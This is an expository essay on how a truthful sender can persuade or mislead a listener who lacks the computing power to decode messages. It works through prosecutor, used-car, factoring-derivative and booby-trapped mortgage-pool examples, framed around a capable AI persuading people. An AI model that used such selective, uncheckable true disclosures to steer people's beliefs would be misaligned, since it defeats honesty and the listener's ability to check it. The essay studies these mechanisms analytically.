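# Truthful persuasion of listeners with limited computing power

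## The limit on truthful persuasion and the computing it takes for granted

Truthful persuasion means trying to change what someone believes without asserting anything false. A prosecutor does it by deciding which forensic tests to order, and a car seller by deciding whether to hand over the inspection report. The sender chooses what to say, and the listener (economists say "receiver") forms a belief from it. A truthful sender may select, order and format facts as it likes. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) cites an estimate that persuasion of all kinds makes up 30 percent of the American economy.

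Economic theory gives the listener two protections against a truthful sender. One is a limit on how often the sender can raise the listener's confidence in a claim to a given level. The other is unravelling, in which the sender ends up revealing everything because listeners read silence as bad news. Both results assume a listener who draws every correct inference from the message, from how the sender chose it and from what it leaves out. Drawing these inferences takes computation, which the theory usually ignores, and some calculations are beyond any person or computer. This omission matters most when the sender can calculate things that the listener cannot, as a very capable AI system talking to a person might.

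### A prosecutor who cannot lie

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates the limit with a prosecutor and a judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and both the prosecutor and the judge know this. The judge wants the right verdict and considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts when she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He must by law report the full outcome of his investigation, but he designs the investigation, choosing whom to subpoena, which tests to run, and what to ask the expert witness.

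If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everybody, because the 0.3 probability of guilt is below the 0.5 she needs to convict. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts only the 30 guilty defendants in every 100. He gets more convictions with an inquiry that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the defendants it points to are guilty, so a judge who sees that result correctly puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 and convicts. (Kamenica and Gentzkow break ties in the prosecutor's favour, but an inquiry that points to guilt for slightly fewer innocent defendants gets almost as many convictions without a tie.) She convicts 60 defendants in 100 even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the inquiry to get this result.

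He cannot get 61 convictions. At least half of the people she convicts must be guilty, or she would not convict them, and only 30 people are guilty.

The prior is the probability a listener gives a claim before hearing the message, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. In the example, the judge's posterior is 0.5 in 60 cases and 0 in the other 40, so it averages 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the prior. Correct posteriors always average to the prior, because a message sorts the defendants into groups, and the guilty shares of the groups, weighted by group size, must add up to the guilty share of the whole. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that every spread of posteriors that averages to the prior results from some inquiry. The averaging rule is therefore the only constraint that correct updating puts on the sender.

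This implies a ceiling on F, the probability that the message leaves the listener with credence q or higher in a claim with prior p.

1. The posteriors average to p.
2. The messages that leave the listener at q or higher contribute at least F × q to that average, and no other message contributes less than zero, so F × q ≤ p.
3. Hence F ≤ p/q.

We call this the belief limit. For the prosecutor it is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which is the conviction rate he achieves. In Dughmi and Xu's version of the story, the prior is one third and the prosecutor wins convictions just under two thirds of the time. The limit is much lower for less likely claims. A sender can raise a listener's confidence in a claim from a prior of 1 percent to 90 percent at most one time in 90.

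The limit is tighter for false claims. When the listener's confidence reaches q, the claim is true with probability at least q, and the probability that the claim is true and the listener reaches q is at most p. A false claim therefore reaches q with probability at most p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)). For the innocent defendants this is three in seven, exactly the share the judge convicts. For the 1 percent claim and 90 percent confidence it is one in 891. The bound limits how often a listener becomes confident in a false claim, but one unlucky test result can still raise the probability of an innocent person's guilt from 0.3 to near certainty.

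Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender must publicly fix the design of the inquiry in advance and cannot hide the result. This is a strong condition, though some real settings come near it, such as medical journals' requirement that researchers register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. Most senders make no such commitment, but the limit applies to them too, because Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who can commit gains at least as much as a sender in any other communication game. The three-line derivation requires only that posteriors average to the prior, not that the sender commits. Calibration, meaning that claims the listener holds with credence q turn out true a share q of the time, is enough for the limit to hold.

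Applying the belief limit requires the right prior. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, both parties know it. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the judge knows the prior, but the prosecutor is new to the job and knows only that the court convicts 40 percent of defendants. He can use the belief limit to infer a minimum for the prior. If the judge convicts only when she believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, at least 20 percent of defendants must be guilty.

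### Why silence gives a seller away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, independently identified the other protection, which applies when a sender holds evidence and can choose whether to show it.

Suppose that used cars are equally likely to be good, fair or poor, worth $12,000, $6,000 and $3,000 respectively. Every seller has an inspection report that she can show or withhold but cannot alter, and the buyer pays whatever he expects the car to be worth. If every seller withheld her report, he would pay the average, $7,000. The owner of a good car therefore shows her report and gets $12,000. The sellers who still withhold their reports have fair or poor cars, so the buyer pays them the average of those two values, $4,500. The owner of a fair car would have withheld her report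 at $7,000, but at $4,500 she does better to show it and get $6,000. Only the owners of poor cars still withhold their reports, so the buyer pays them $3,000 and ends up knowing the quality of every car.

Milgrom's proof uses the same averaging rule as the belief limit instead of step-by-step unwinding. A seller can always show everything, so whatever she does instead must leave the buyer's estimate at least as high as the true value. If the buyer forms his estimates correctly, their average equals the average true value. Since the estimates are never below the true values and have the same average, they must equal the true values, so no seller succeeds in hiding anything that matters.

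In Milgrom's own model, which is richer than the car lot example, the salesman has many pieces of data and can be vague about any of them, for instance by saying that the product "meets or exceeds" some standard. When the buyer hears a report, he asks which data would have led this salesman to make it. Milgrom shows that in equilibrium the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism", assuming the worst that is consistent with the report, and the salesman does best to disclose everything.

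Unravelling depends on several conditions. Hotz and Xiao state it for markets where sellers can disclose quality verifiably and at negligible cost, and *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* adds that antifraud law must be strong enough to hold sellers to the truth. Milgrom himself points to a more awkward condition, which is that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", so a seller cannot pretend to have less evidence than she has.

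Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, studies senders who cannot prove that they have disclosed all their evidence. A new hedge fund trades its own money before it opens to outsiders, and investors do not know when the trading began. The manager can drop a bad first year and show only the returns since. There might have been an earlier stretch however long a record she shows. Full revelation therefore fails even though Jiang's investors calculate perfectly, because they know too little about the sender. To isolate the effect of limited computing, suppose instead that the listener knows what the sender wants and what evidence it could hold, and lacks only the computing power to work out what follows.

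### What the listener has to work out

To update correctly, the listener uses Bayes' rule. A state is one complete way that things might be. To find a state's posterior probability, the listener multiplies its prior by the probability that the sender would send this message in that state, then divides by the sum of the same product over every possible state. The judge has two states to add up, so she can do the calculation in her head.

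Even a small example from Dughmi and Xu requires the listener to do some calculation. An adviser knows how two stocks will perform. Each is independently, and with equal chance, a dud (short-term return 0), steady (slightly over 1) or flashy (2). The investor cares about the short-term return, but the adviser wants him to buy a steady stock, because only steady stocks pay off in the long run. The adviser's rule, which the investor knows, is to recommend the steady stock if exactly one of them is steady and otherwise to pick at random. To decide whether to follow a recommendation to buy the first stock, the investor has to consider nine combinations. The adviser always recommends the first stock in two of them, never in another two, and half the time in the other five. The recommendation therefore raises the chance that the first stock is steady from 1/3 to 5/9 and leaves its expected short-term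 return slightly above that of the second, so the investor follows it.

With twenty stocks there would be about 3.5 billion combinations. Having many combinations does not prove that a problem is hard, because there may be a method that avoids going through them all. Dughmi and Xu give an efficient way to compute the adviser's best rule when all the stocks follow the same odds. When the odds differ, they show that nobody should expect an efficient way to compute her best payoff exactly. Outside toy examples, it may not even be clear what the possible states are. In *bayesian persuasion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong that applies the model to persuasive AI, one contributor expects that defining the possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases.

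Between them, the judge, the buyer and the investor work out which states the stated facts rule out, how likely the message was in each state, and what the sender would have said if things had been different. The two protections depend on this work in different ways.

| Calculation | Belief limit | Unravelling |
|---|---|---|
| What the stated facts imply | Needed: a state that the facts rule out gets probability zero | Needed: it fixes the worst case that the facts still allow |
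| How likely the message was in each state | The core of the calculation | Needed only as a yes or no: would this sender have sent it? |
| What the sender would have said in every other state | Needed when the sender has not announced its rule beforehand | The core of the calculation |

A listener who ignores the likelihoods can be persuaded beyond the belief limit without being told a lie. Suppose the prosecutor's judge takes "the inquiry points to guilt" as proof, forgetting that it also points to guilt for three in seven of the innocent. She then becomes certain of guilt in 60 cases out of 100, twice the belief limit for certainty, which is 0.3/1, or 30 cases. A buyer makes the corresponding mistake with silence if he never asks what the owner of a better car would have done. He treats silence as no news and keeps offering $7,000, so the owners of fair and poor cars withhold their reports.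 Both are face-value listeners, who update on the stated facts but not on how the sender chose them.

In 1981 Milgrom suggested extending his model with constraints on the players' abilities "to transmit, receive, or process information". He worked out a simple case in which the buyer can take in only a fixed number of the salesman's facts. The salesman reports his most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one. This buyer still reasons without error about the facts he takes in. A listener who hears everything but cannot work out what it means is a different case, and describing it requires some terms from computer science.

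### When a calculation is out of reach

Computer scientists call a calculation feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which is known as polynomial growth. Putting a guest list in alphabetical order is feasible, because doubling the number of guests makes even a slow method take only about four times as long. Trying every way of dividing the guests between two rooms is infeasible, because each extra guest doubles the work, and 100 guests can be divided in about 10³⁰ ways. The definition is rough, since a calculation whose running time grows with the fiftieth power of the size counts as feasible but is useless in practice. It is still accurate enough to base a theory on.

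Now suppose that some of the guests have quarrelled, and the host wants to seat everybody at three large tables with no two enemies together. She can check a proposed seating plan in minutes by going down the list of quarrels, but finding one may take far longer. Basu and Sabin (2026) make the same point with Sudoku in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*. A finished grid takes seconds to check, but an empty one can be painstaking to fill. NP is the class of problems whose solutions computers can check quickly, and P is the class of problems they can solve quickly. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same.

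A problem is NP-hard if a fast general method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. The three-table problem is NP-hard, but the two-table version is easy. You can seat one guest, put all his enemies at the other table, put all of their enemies at the first, and continue until everyone has a seat or two enemies end up together. Small changes to a problem can determine whether solving it is feasible, and intuition is a poor guide to which changes matter.

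Showing that something exists also differs from showing that it does not. A sceptical host can be convinced that a plan exists by being shown one. She can sometimes be convinced that there is none just as easily, for example by being shown four guests who are all enemies of one another. But some lists allow no plan even though they contain no such foursome. Five guests in a ring, each an enemy of both neighbours, already need all three tables, so a sixth guest who is an enemy of all five has nowhere to sit. For long lists, nobody knows a kind of short proof that always works. The question "is there no such plan?" belongs to the class coNP, which is NP with the yes and no answers swapped. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ, in which case any fixed method of proof leaves some true statements of this form without a short proof. The statement that Milgrom's buyer needs to verify,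 "I have reported everything I know", is also a claim that something does not exist.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. No known method deals quickly with every guest list, but many lists are easy. If quarrels are rare, almost any sensible method finds a plan. If nearly everyone has quarrelled, it is quick to find four guests who have all quarrelled with one another, which rules out any plan. Researchers are still working on how often hard problems are hard, and Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) covers some of that work. This matters for persuasion because a sender who wants to leave a listener stuck needs a way to produce hard instances, and NP-hardness alone does not provide one.

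Encryption needs problems that are hard nearly every time, since a cipher that failed for one key in ten would be useless. It also provides the most familiar example of computational indistinguishability. Two kinds of object are computationally indistinguishable if no feasible calculation can tell them apart noticeably better than guessing, although unlimited computing could. As far as anyone knows, a well-encrypted message and a string of random characters of the same length are such a pair. An ideal Bayesian, with unlimited computing power, could try every key and see which one yields readable text, but a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many for any actual reader to try.

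All of this rests on the conjecture that P differs from NP. Basu and Sabin reported in late November 2026 that the question was still open, that most computer scientists believe the classes differ, and that even a proof that they are equal might not provide a method fast enough to use. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic has published a proof by one of its AI models that an algebraic counterpart of P differs from the matching counterpart of NP. Software has checked the logic, but no human mathematician had done so when Anthropic published the proof, and it does not settle P versus NP. Twyman's blog post *Another AI Breakthrough* describes a claimed method for one NP-hard problem that is much faster than specialists had thought possible, though still too slow for large inputs. The post passes on a chatbot's explanation, so it deserves little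 weight. It is therefore safer to call NP-hard problems infeasible than to estimate how long they take.

Encryption looks secure for now. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes American security agencies as saying that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to it, though the National Security Agency is pressing government bodies to upgrade. Encryption could be less secure against a party with a secret shortcut. Basu and Sabin quote the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who relies on sources their article does not identify, as "virtually certain" that AI laboratories have unpublished cryptographic discoveries. Whether or not he is right, a computation is infeasible only relative to the methods a party has, and the sender and listener may have different ones.

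Suppose a listener knows the sender's aims and the evidence it could hold but can carry out only feasible computation. The sender never says anything false and may have ample computing power. How often can the sender make the listener highly confident in an improbable claim, and does its silence still reveal that it is hiding something?

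## A published number whose factors hold the answer

Suppose a listener gives a disputed claim a probability of 25 percent, and the sender knows whether it is true. She publishes 39,888,977, the product of two primes, and truthfully adds that the claim is true if and only if the smaller prime ends in 3. Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. If the claim is true, she picks a smaller prime that ends in 3, and if it is false, she picks one that ends in 1, 7 or 9, each equally often. She picks the larger prime without regard to the claim.

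A listener with a calculator can find the answer in an afternoon by dividing 39,888,977 by each prime in turn. After about 750 divisions he reaches 5,683, which goes in exactly 7,019 times. The smaller prime ends in 3, so the claim is true. He can't skip the divisions by looking at the last digit of the published number. That digit is 7, and 1 × 7, 3 × 9, 7 × 1 and 9 × 3 all end in 7, so the smaller prime could end in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

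*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) uses the same two primes to explain the idea, then imagines a product with 1,000 digits. Anyone can make such a number by multiplying two large primes, and it fits in a paragraph of text, but no machine could recover the primes in any plausible time. The sender knows the primes because she started with them, so she doesn't need a better computer than the listener's. A listener with unlimited computing power would factor the number and become certain, but a real listener would still be at 25 percent.

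The example relies on slightly more than the difficulty of factoring, since somebody might guess a prime's last digit without finding the prime. Nobody knows a feasible way to do that, and a sender worried about it could publish an encrypted answer instead.

Public factoring records are far short of 1,000 digits. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that Eric Lu of Cognition factored a 260-digit challenge number in September 2026 by a known method, using about 4,900 days of graphics-chip time. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026) reports that Steve Weis of Anthropic factored a number of about 270 digits the same month. By the standard formula for the running time of Lu's method, factoring a 1,000-digit number would take roughly 10¹⁹ times as much work as a 260-digit one. In late November, rumours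 spread that an AI laboratory could factor the 617-digit numbers that protect much of the web. *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎？* (路老闆, 2026) reports that no government, company or research team had announced this by 5 December. A large enough quantum computer could factor such numbers, but nobody has built one, and Arora and colleagues set the possibility aside because factoring is only their illustration.

### Which protection survives

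The listener who ignores the number learns nothing, and his belief stays at 25 percent. He is not misled, because 25 of every 100 such claims are true. The sender has not raised his belief at all, though the belief limit would allow her to raise it to 50 percent half of the time.

Unravelling does worse. The sender has disclosed everything, in the sense that the published facts leave only one possibility, yet the listener learns nothing from them. The usual exceptions to unravelling don't explain this. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) covers two of them, managers for whom disclosure costs more than it can earn and managers who may have no information to disclose. Here publication is free and the listener knows that the sender has the answer. Milgrom's proof fails at the step that assures a seller of at least the true value if she shows everything, because the owner of a good car who shows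 everything in a form that nobody can read may still get the price of an average car.

The listener in the factoring example can ask for the factors. A sender who multiplied two primes can publish them along with the product, and anybody can check them with one multiplication. Researchers who study debates between AI systems use factoring to make the same point. If the claim is true, the sender gains by publishing the primes. Suppose that senders therefore publish the primes for the 25 true claims in every 100 and only the product for the 75 false ones. A listener who sees only a product, and stays at 25 percent because he can't factor it, then gives 25 percent credence to claims that are never true. He makes the same mistake as the car buyer who keeps offering $7,000 to owners who withhold their reports. Ignoring what you cannot check is safe only if the sender would have sent something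 equally hard to check whatever the truth was. Asking for proof also works only if a short proof exists, and claims that something does not exist may not have one.

A face-value listener makes this mistake, but a wary listener allows for how the sender chose her message and for what he cannot calculate.

Suppose the sender publishes a 1,000-digit product, keeps its two prime factors secret, and gives two true hints: the smaller prime does not end in 1, and it does not end in 7. The face-value listener rules out two of the four possible endings, so the listener's belief that the prime ends in 3 rises from 25 to 50 percent. But the sender can find two true hints that don't mention 3 whatever the ending is. If the prime ends in 3, she can rule out any two of the other three endings, and if it ends in 9, she can still rule out 1 and 7. She can therefore bring the face-value listener to 50 percent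 every time, twice as often as the belief limit allows.

The wary listener asks how likely these two hints were in each case. If the prime ends in 3 and she chooses among the wrong endings at random, the chance that she names 1 and 7 is one in three. If it ends in 9, she has to name them. The two endings were equally likely beforehand, so the odds of 3 against 9 are now one to three, and his probability that the prime ends in 3 is back at 25 percent. (The Monty Hall problem, about a game show host who opens a losing door, works the same way.) He reaches this answer without factoring anything, on the same computer as the face-value listener. Some economic models assume a face-value listener. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024), for instance, the receiver simply updates on whatever facts the sender reports.

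### The factoring derivative

Arora and colleagues apply the factoring example to derivatives, which are contracts whose payoff depends on some other quantity. An ordinary derivative is easy to price in principle. The slides for their talk, *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, begin with a contract that pays $1 million if the Dow Jones index is above 11,000 a year from now. Its fair price is $1 million times the probability that this happens. The next contract pays if the index equals the first five digits of a factor of a 10,000-digit number, and the slides show two question marks in place of its price.

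The 2012 paper describes a contract that contains a 1,000-digit number and pays only if one of the number's factors ends in the digit that matches next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number. The seller knows the factors and so can value the contract about as well as anyone can forecast unemployment, "yet even Goldman Sachs would have no idea what to pay for it".

Suppose the contract pays $100 if the unemployment rate, rounded to a whole percent, matches the last digit of either prime factor of the published number. The number ends in 7, and forecasters think unemployment is equally likely to round to 3 or 4 percent. No factor of an odd number ends in 4, so the contract can pay only if the rate rounds to 3. The primes end either in 3 and 9, which makes the contract worth $50, or in 1 and 7, which makes it worthless. A buyer who takes the contract at face value treats these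 two cases as equally likely and pays $25. The seller therefore writes only worthless contracts and collects $25 for each, although everything in them is true. A wary buyer realizes that a seller with a good contract would show him the primes, so he pays $50 if he sees primes ending in 3 and 9 and nothing otherwise.

Arora and colleagues admit that no market trades anything like this. They mainly study asset pools with planted bad loans, where an honest seller has nothing as convenient as two primes to show.

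### Why calibration is enough

The belief limit held for the listener who stayed at 25 percent, even though he did nothing resembling Bayes' rule, because the limit requires only calibration. Let p be the share of such claims that are true, and let F be the probability that the listener ends up with credence q or higher.

1. The true claims that reach credence q are some of the true claims, so p ≥ P(claim true and credence at least q).
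2. Claims that a calibrated listener holds with credence r are true a share r of the time. Among all those he holds with credence q or higher, at least a share q are therefore true, so P(claim true and credence at least q) ≥ q × F.
3. Hence p ≥ q × F, and F ≤ p/q.

It doesn't matter how the listener arrived at his credences, how much he computed, or whether he understood the sender's rule. He doesn't need to know p, which here is a fact about the claims, not his opinion. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to drop the assumption that sender and listener share a prior. It requires only that the sender's predictions be right on average for each decision they lead to. With a single listener, its sender does as well as a Bayesian persuader who knew the prior.

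A listener can also enforce calibration by keeping records. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study an expert who repeatedly makes forecasts to a listener who knows neither the true odds nor her strategy. He compares her past forecasts with what happened, believes her while the record is good, and penalises her when it is not. In their example, the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8. An honest forecaster predicts an 80 percent chance of rain after a rainy day and 20 percent after a dry one. A forecaster who blurs these into 60 and 40 percent also passes, because it rains on 60 percent of the days when she says 60 and 40 percent of the days when she says 40. A forecaster who says 100 and 0 percent fails. Jain and Perchet prove that an expert who knows the odds can get exactly as much in the long run as Kamenica and Gentzkow's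 sender. The test therefore keeps her within the belief limit, but it doesn't force her to reveal everything she knows.

Their listener takes each forecast at face value, which is safe because he finds out each time whether it rained and can keep a record. Someone who never learns which of the claims behind the 1,000-digit numbers were true can't keep such a record.

Real listeners are not perfectly calibrated either. Suppose claims they hold with credence r are true at least r − e of the time, for some error e smaller than q. The second step then gives (q − e) × F instead of q × F, and the limit becomes p/(q − e). For a claim with a prior of 1 percent and a target of 90 percent, an error of five points raises the limit from one time in 90 to one in 85, which makes little difference.

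This is only true if the error is small at every level of credence, because a listener whose average error is small can still be badly wrong about the few things he is surest of. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) studies a sender whose predictions may contain up to a fixed amount of error. In the main case, this error is averaged over all predictions, as is usual in machine learning. If a listener's average error is e, the argument yields only p ≥ q × F − e, so the ceiling on F is (p + e)/q. With the same numbers that is one time in 15, six times the original limit. The sender reaches it by using all the allowed error on the claims she cares about. The listener gives 90 percent to one claim in 15, although only 15 percent of those claims are true, and correctly gives zero to all the rest. Feng and Tang's best sender behaves similarly, with predictions that are too high at the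 top of the scale, too low at the bottom and accurate in between.

### What ignoring the message costs

A listener can easily be calibrated by ignoring everyone and always answering with the base rate. With the 1,000-digit number, this listener treats every claim as probably false and is wrong roughly 25% of the time, while a listener who could factor the number would never be wrong.

Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, shows that no feasible method of reading messages recovers even part of the difference for every kind of message. Liu's decision maker knows exactly how the world produces the signal she sees, just as an investor may know how a company's accounts, reporting choices and audit produce its published results. But the decision maker still has to work out the probability of that signal in each state.

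A judge for whom a wrong verdict is worth half as much as a right one can get at least half of her best possible payoff by always acquitting. Liu proves that if P differs from NP, no feasible method of reading the evidence can guarantee her more than half, even 51 percent, for every possible inquiry and result. This remains true when each inquiry has only two possible results. The proof builds logic puzzles into the inquiry. A certain result can arise in a given state only if the puzzle attached to that state has a solution, so a rule that always extracted useful information from the result would also solve the puzzles.

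Because a guarantee for every result is a lot to ask, Liu also considers methods that need to do well only on average. Under a different unproved assumption, Liu still finds that none beats ignoring the message for every inquiry. The difficulty depends on how many messages are possible. If there are few, the listener can run the sender's procedure many times for each state, count how often the message he received comes up, and compare the counts. The judge could do this with the prosecutor's inquiry, but not with 1,000-digit products, because he could run the procedure for the rest of his life without seeing the same number twice.

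These theorems are about the worst inquiries anyone could design. Most messages people receive do not contain logic puzzles, and listeners do better by reading them carefully. But a sender who wants to write an unreadable message can look for the bad cases.

### Being unsure of what follows

Standard probability theory cannot describe this listener. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Arithmetic implies that the smaller factor of 39,888,977 ends in 3, so a reasoner who obeys this rule must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, and *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) traces its recognition back to at least 1950.

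In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the rule, so that an implication constrains a reasoner only once he has established it. In 1983 Daniel Garber connected logical omniscience with a puzzle about scientific evidence. Einstein's theory of gravity won credit for explaining an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. A perfect reasoner would already have taken the oddity into account, so it should have added no support for the theory. Garber proposed letting a reasoner be uncertain about an implication, as he can be about the weather, so that physicists gained evidence when they learned that the theory implied the oddity.

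Hacking and Garber allow a listener to give 25 percent probability to one possible last digit of a prime, and to change his mind when someone shows him the prime. They do not say what probability he should give an implication before he sees a proof, so their proposals do not limit how far a sender can sway him by choosing which implications to prove.

The classic argument for the probability rules is that someone who breaks them will accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, on which he is certain to lose. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Ellery Eells with observing in 1990 that a bookmaker can make such bets with anybody if he knows one logical fact that the other person doesn't. This works even against the calibrated listener. If he is willing to buy or sell, at 25 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, the sender buys when it is true and sells when it is false, making 37.5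 cents per ticket on average.

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting test but limit the gamblers' computing power. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices at which anyone can trade. Their requirement, the logical induction criterion, is roughly that no trading strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. They also construct an algorithm that meets it. If no feasible method predicts the late digits of π, the algorithm learns to assign a probability of about 10 percent to a particular late digit being 7. Suppose an endless series of products is published, a quarter of them have a smaller prime ending in 3, and no feasible method can tell which. The algorithm's probability that a given product is one of them should then settle near 25 percent.

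This is an impressive result about what good reasoning could look like, but it was not designed for a listener facing an adversary. The theorems apply to series of statements that some polynomial-time procedure generates, and a sender with more computing power can choose a series outside that class. The guarantee of calibration also weakens if the frequency of true statements never settles. Garrabrant and colleagues construct such a series, in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 statements and so on. For each block, one unpredictable digit of π makes all the statements true or all of them false. The right probability is 50 percent every time, but at the end of a long block the reasoner's record looks very poor.

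A more serious problem is that the criterion concerns only the long run. A reasoner can believe nonsense on any finite number of days and still satisfy it, so the criterion places no limit on a sender who needs to persuade somebody only once. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical".

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) measure how much usable information a message gives a particular kind of reader. They fix the set of prediction rules that the reader can use, then compare the average score of the best rule that uses the message with that of the best rule that doesn't. The improvement is the usable information. If the set contains every possible rule, this equals the standard measure from Claude Shannon's information theory. A listener who puts the probability at 25 percent is missing 0.81 bits.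 The 1,000-digit number supplies all 0.81 bits to a reader with unlimited computing power and practically none to anybody else. Publishing its prime factors supplies all of them to everybody.

In Shannon's theory, processing a message cannot add to the information in it. Processing can increase usable information, however, and Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message protected by RSA, a cipher that relies on the difficulty of factoring. Measuring usable information can therefore show when a sender has disclosed everything but revealed nothing, which a regulator might find useful.

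Usable information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require the set of rules to include ones that ignore the message. This protects the listener less than it seems to, because usable information is an average and assumes that the reader uses the best rule in the set. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version for single messages, which can be negative. When the prosecutor's inquiry points to an innocent defendant, the judge's probability of guilt rises from 30 to 50 percent, and by this measure she loses about half a bit. The average can also become negative if the sender stops behaving as she did when the reader picked his rule. A buyer who has learned from honest dealers that a missing page in an inspection report means nothing will go on believing it after a dealer starts removing the pages that matter.

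## Mortgage securities with hidden clusters of bad loans

The seller of the factoring derivative can remove all doubt by showing two prime numbers, but even an honest bank that sells mortgage securities may have no such proof. Arora and colleagues study a bank that publishes exactly which loans back each security. The bank keeps secret only which kinds of loan are worthless, and it can use that knowledge when it decides which loans to group together.

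### Why a bank pools its loans

The economist George Akerlof described the underlying problem in 1970. Suppose a working used car is worth $1,000 to a buyer, but one car in five is a worthless "lemon". A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most $800. The owner of a working car will accept that price only if the car is worth at least $200 less to her than to the buyer. This $200 gap is called the lemon cost. Loans have the same problem, because the bank selling them knows more than the buyer about which borrowers will default.

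Pooling reduces it. Take 100 mortgages that each pay $1 million or nothing. The bank sells a claim on the first $80 million that comes in, called the senior tranche, and keeps the rest, the junior tranche, which absorbs the first losses. Products of this kind are collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. If 15 percent of borrowers default instead of 10 percent, the whole pool loses $5 million in expected value, but the senior tranche loses only about $150,000, provided that the defaults are independent. (In the 2011 journal version, Arora and colleagues give the senior tranche a 99.9 percent chance of paying in full at the 15 percent default rate. The correct figure is about 93 percent, though the expected loss is still small.)

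The buyer of a senior tranche needs to know little of what the bank knows about the loans. The finance theorist Peter DeMarzo proved in 2005 that, in his model, selling a senior tranche of a single pool is the bank's best answer to the lemon problem. Buyers can also judge the quality of the loans from how much of the risk the bank keeps.

DeMarzo's bank sells one security. A bank with many pools to fill also has to choose which loans go where.

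### Tipping a pool with a few bad loans

In Arora and colleagues' model, a bank's loans fall into N classes, such as loans made in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. Each loan in a good class repays with probability one half, while every loan in a worthless class defaults. Buyers know that the number of worthless classes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2n, but only the bank knows which classes they are. The bank builds M pools, each with D loans from D different classes, and publishes which loans are in each pool. The simplest security pays a fixed sum unless the defaults in its pool exceed a threshold, in which case it pays nothing.

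In a pool of 10,000 loans that are all from good classes, about 5,000 default, with a standard deviation of 50. Suppose the security pays what 4,850 loans would repay, as long as no more than 5,150 default. That threshold is three standard deviations above the average, so the security fails about one time in 740. If 600 of the loans are replaced with worthless ones, those all default, and so do about half of the other 9,400, for an average of 5,300 defaults. The security then fails 999 times in 1,000. When it fails, the bank owes the buyer nothing and keeps what the 4,700 or so other borrowers repaid.

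The number of defaults in a pool of D good loans typically varies by about half the square root of D, so a few times √D bad loans are enough to outweigh chance variation. Arora and colleagues compare this to an election in which all n voters toss a coin, except for a bloc of about √n who can swing the result. The share of bad loans that the bank needs shrinks as the pool grows, from 6 percent for 10,000 loans to 0.6 percent for a million.

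The bank gains by concentrating the bad loans. Spreading 600 of them over 100 pools, six to a pool, raises the expected number of failed securities by about 0.03, while putting all 600 in one pool adds a nearly certain failure. A bank that wants to pay out as little as possible therefore picks m pools, puts d bad loans in each, and leaves the other pools with slightly fewer bad loans than average. Arora and colleagues call this a booby trap.

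### Searching the published list

The bank's list is like a spreadsheet with a row for each pool, a column for each class, and a tick wherever a pool contains a loan from a class. If the bank has assigned the loans at random, the ticks are scattered evenly. A trap is a set of rows and a set of columns with too many ticks where they cross. The spreadsheet's order doesn't group these rows and columns together, so the trap's ticks don't form a visible block.

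A buyer with unlimited computing power can detect a hidden cluster of bad loans without knowing which classes are worthless. He checks every possible set of 2n columns to see whether any m rows have too many ticks in those columns. If he finds no such rows, the bad loans must be well spread, whichever classes are worthless.

If he does find a trap, he can be nearly certain that the bank planted it. Arora and colleagues prove this by counting. There are at most (N + M)^(n + m) ways to choose n columns and m rows. The probability that any particular choice contains md ticks by accident is at most (N + M)^(−εmd), for some positive constant ε. A trap has far more ticks than rows and columns combined, so the product of these two bounds is close to zero, and so is the probability that the list contains an accidental trap.

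A real buyer cannot run this search, because there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to pick 20 columns out of 100, and a large bank would have thousands of columns. Arora and colleagues assume that there is no shortcut.

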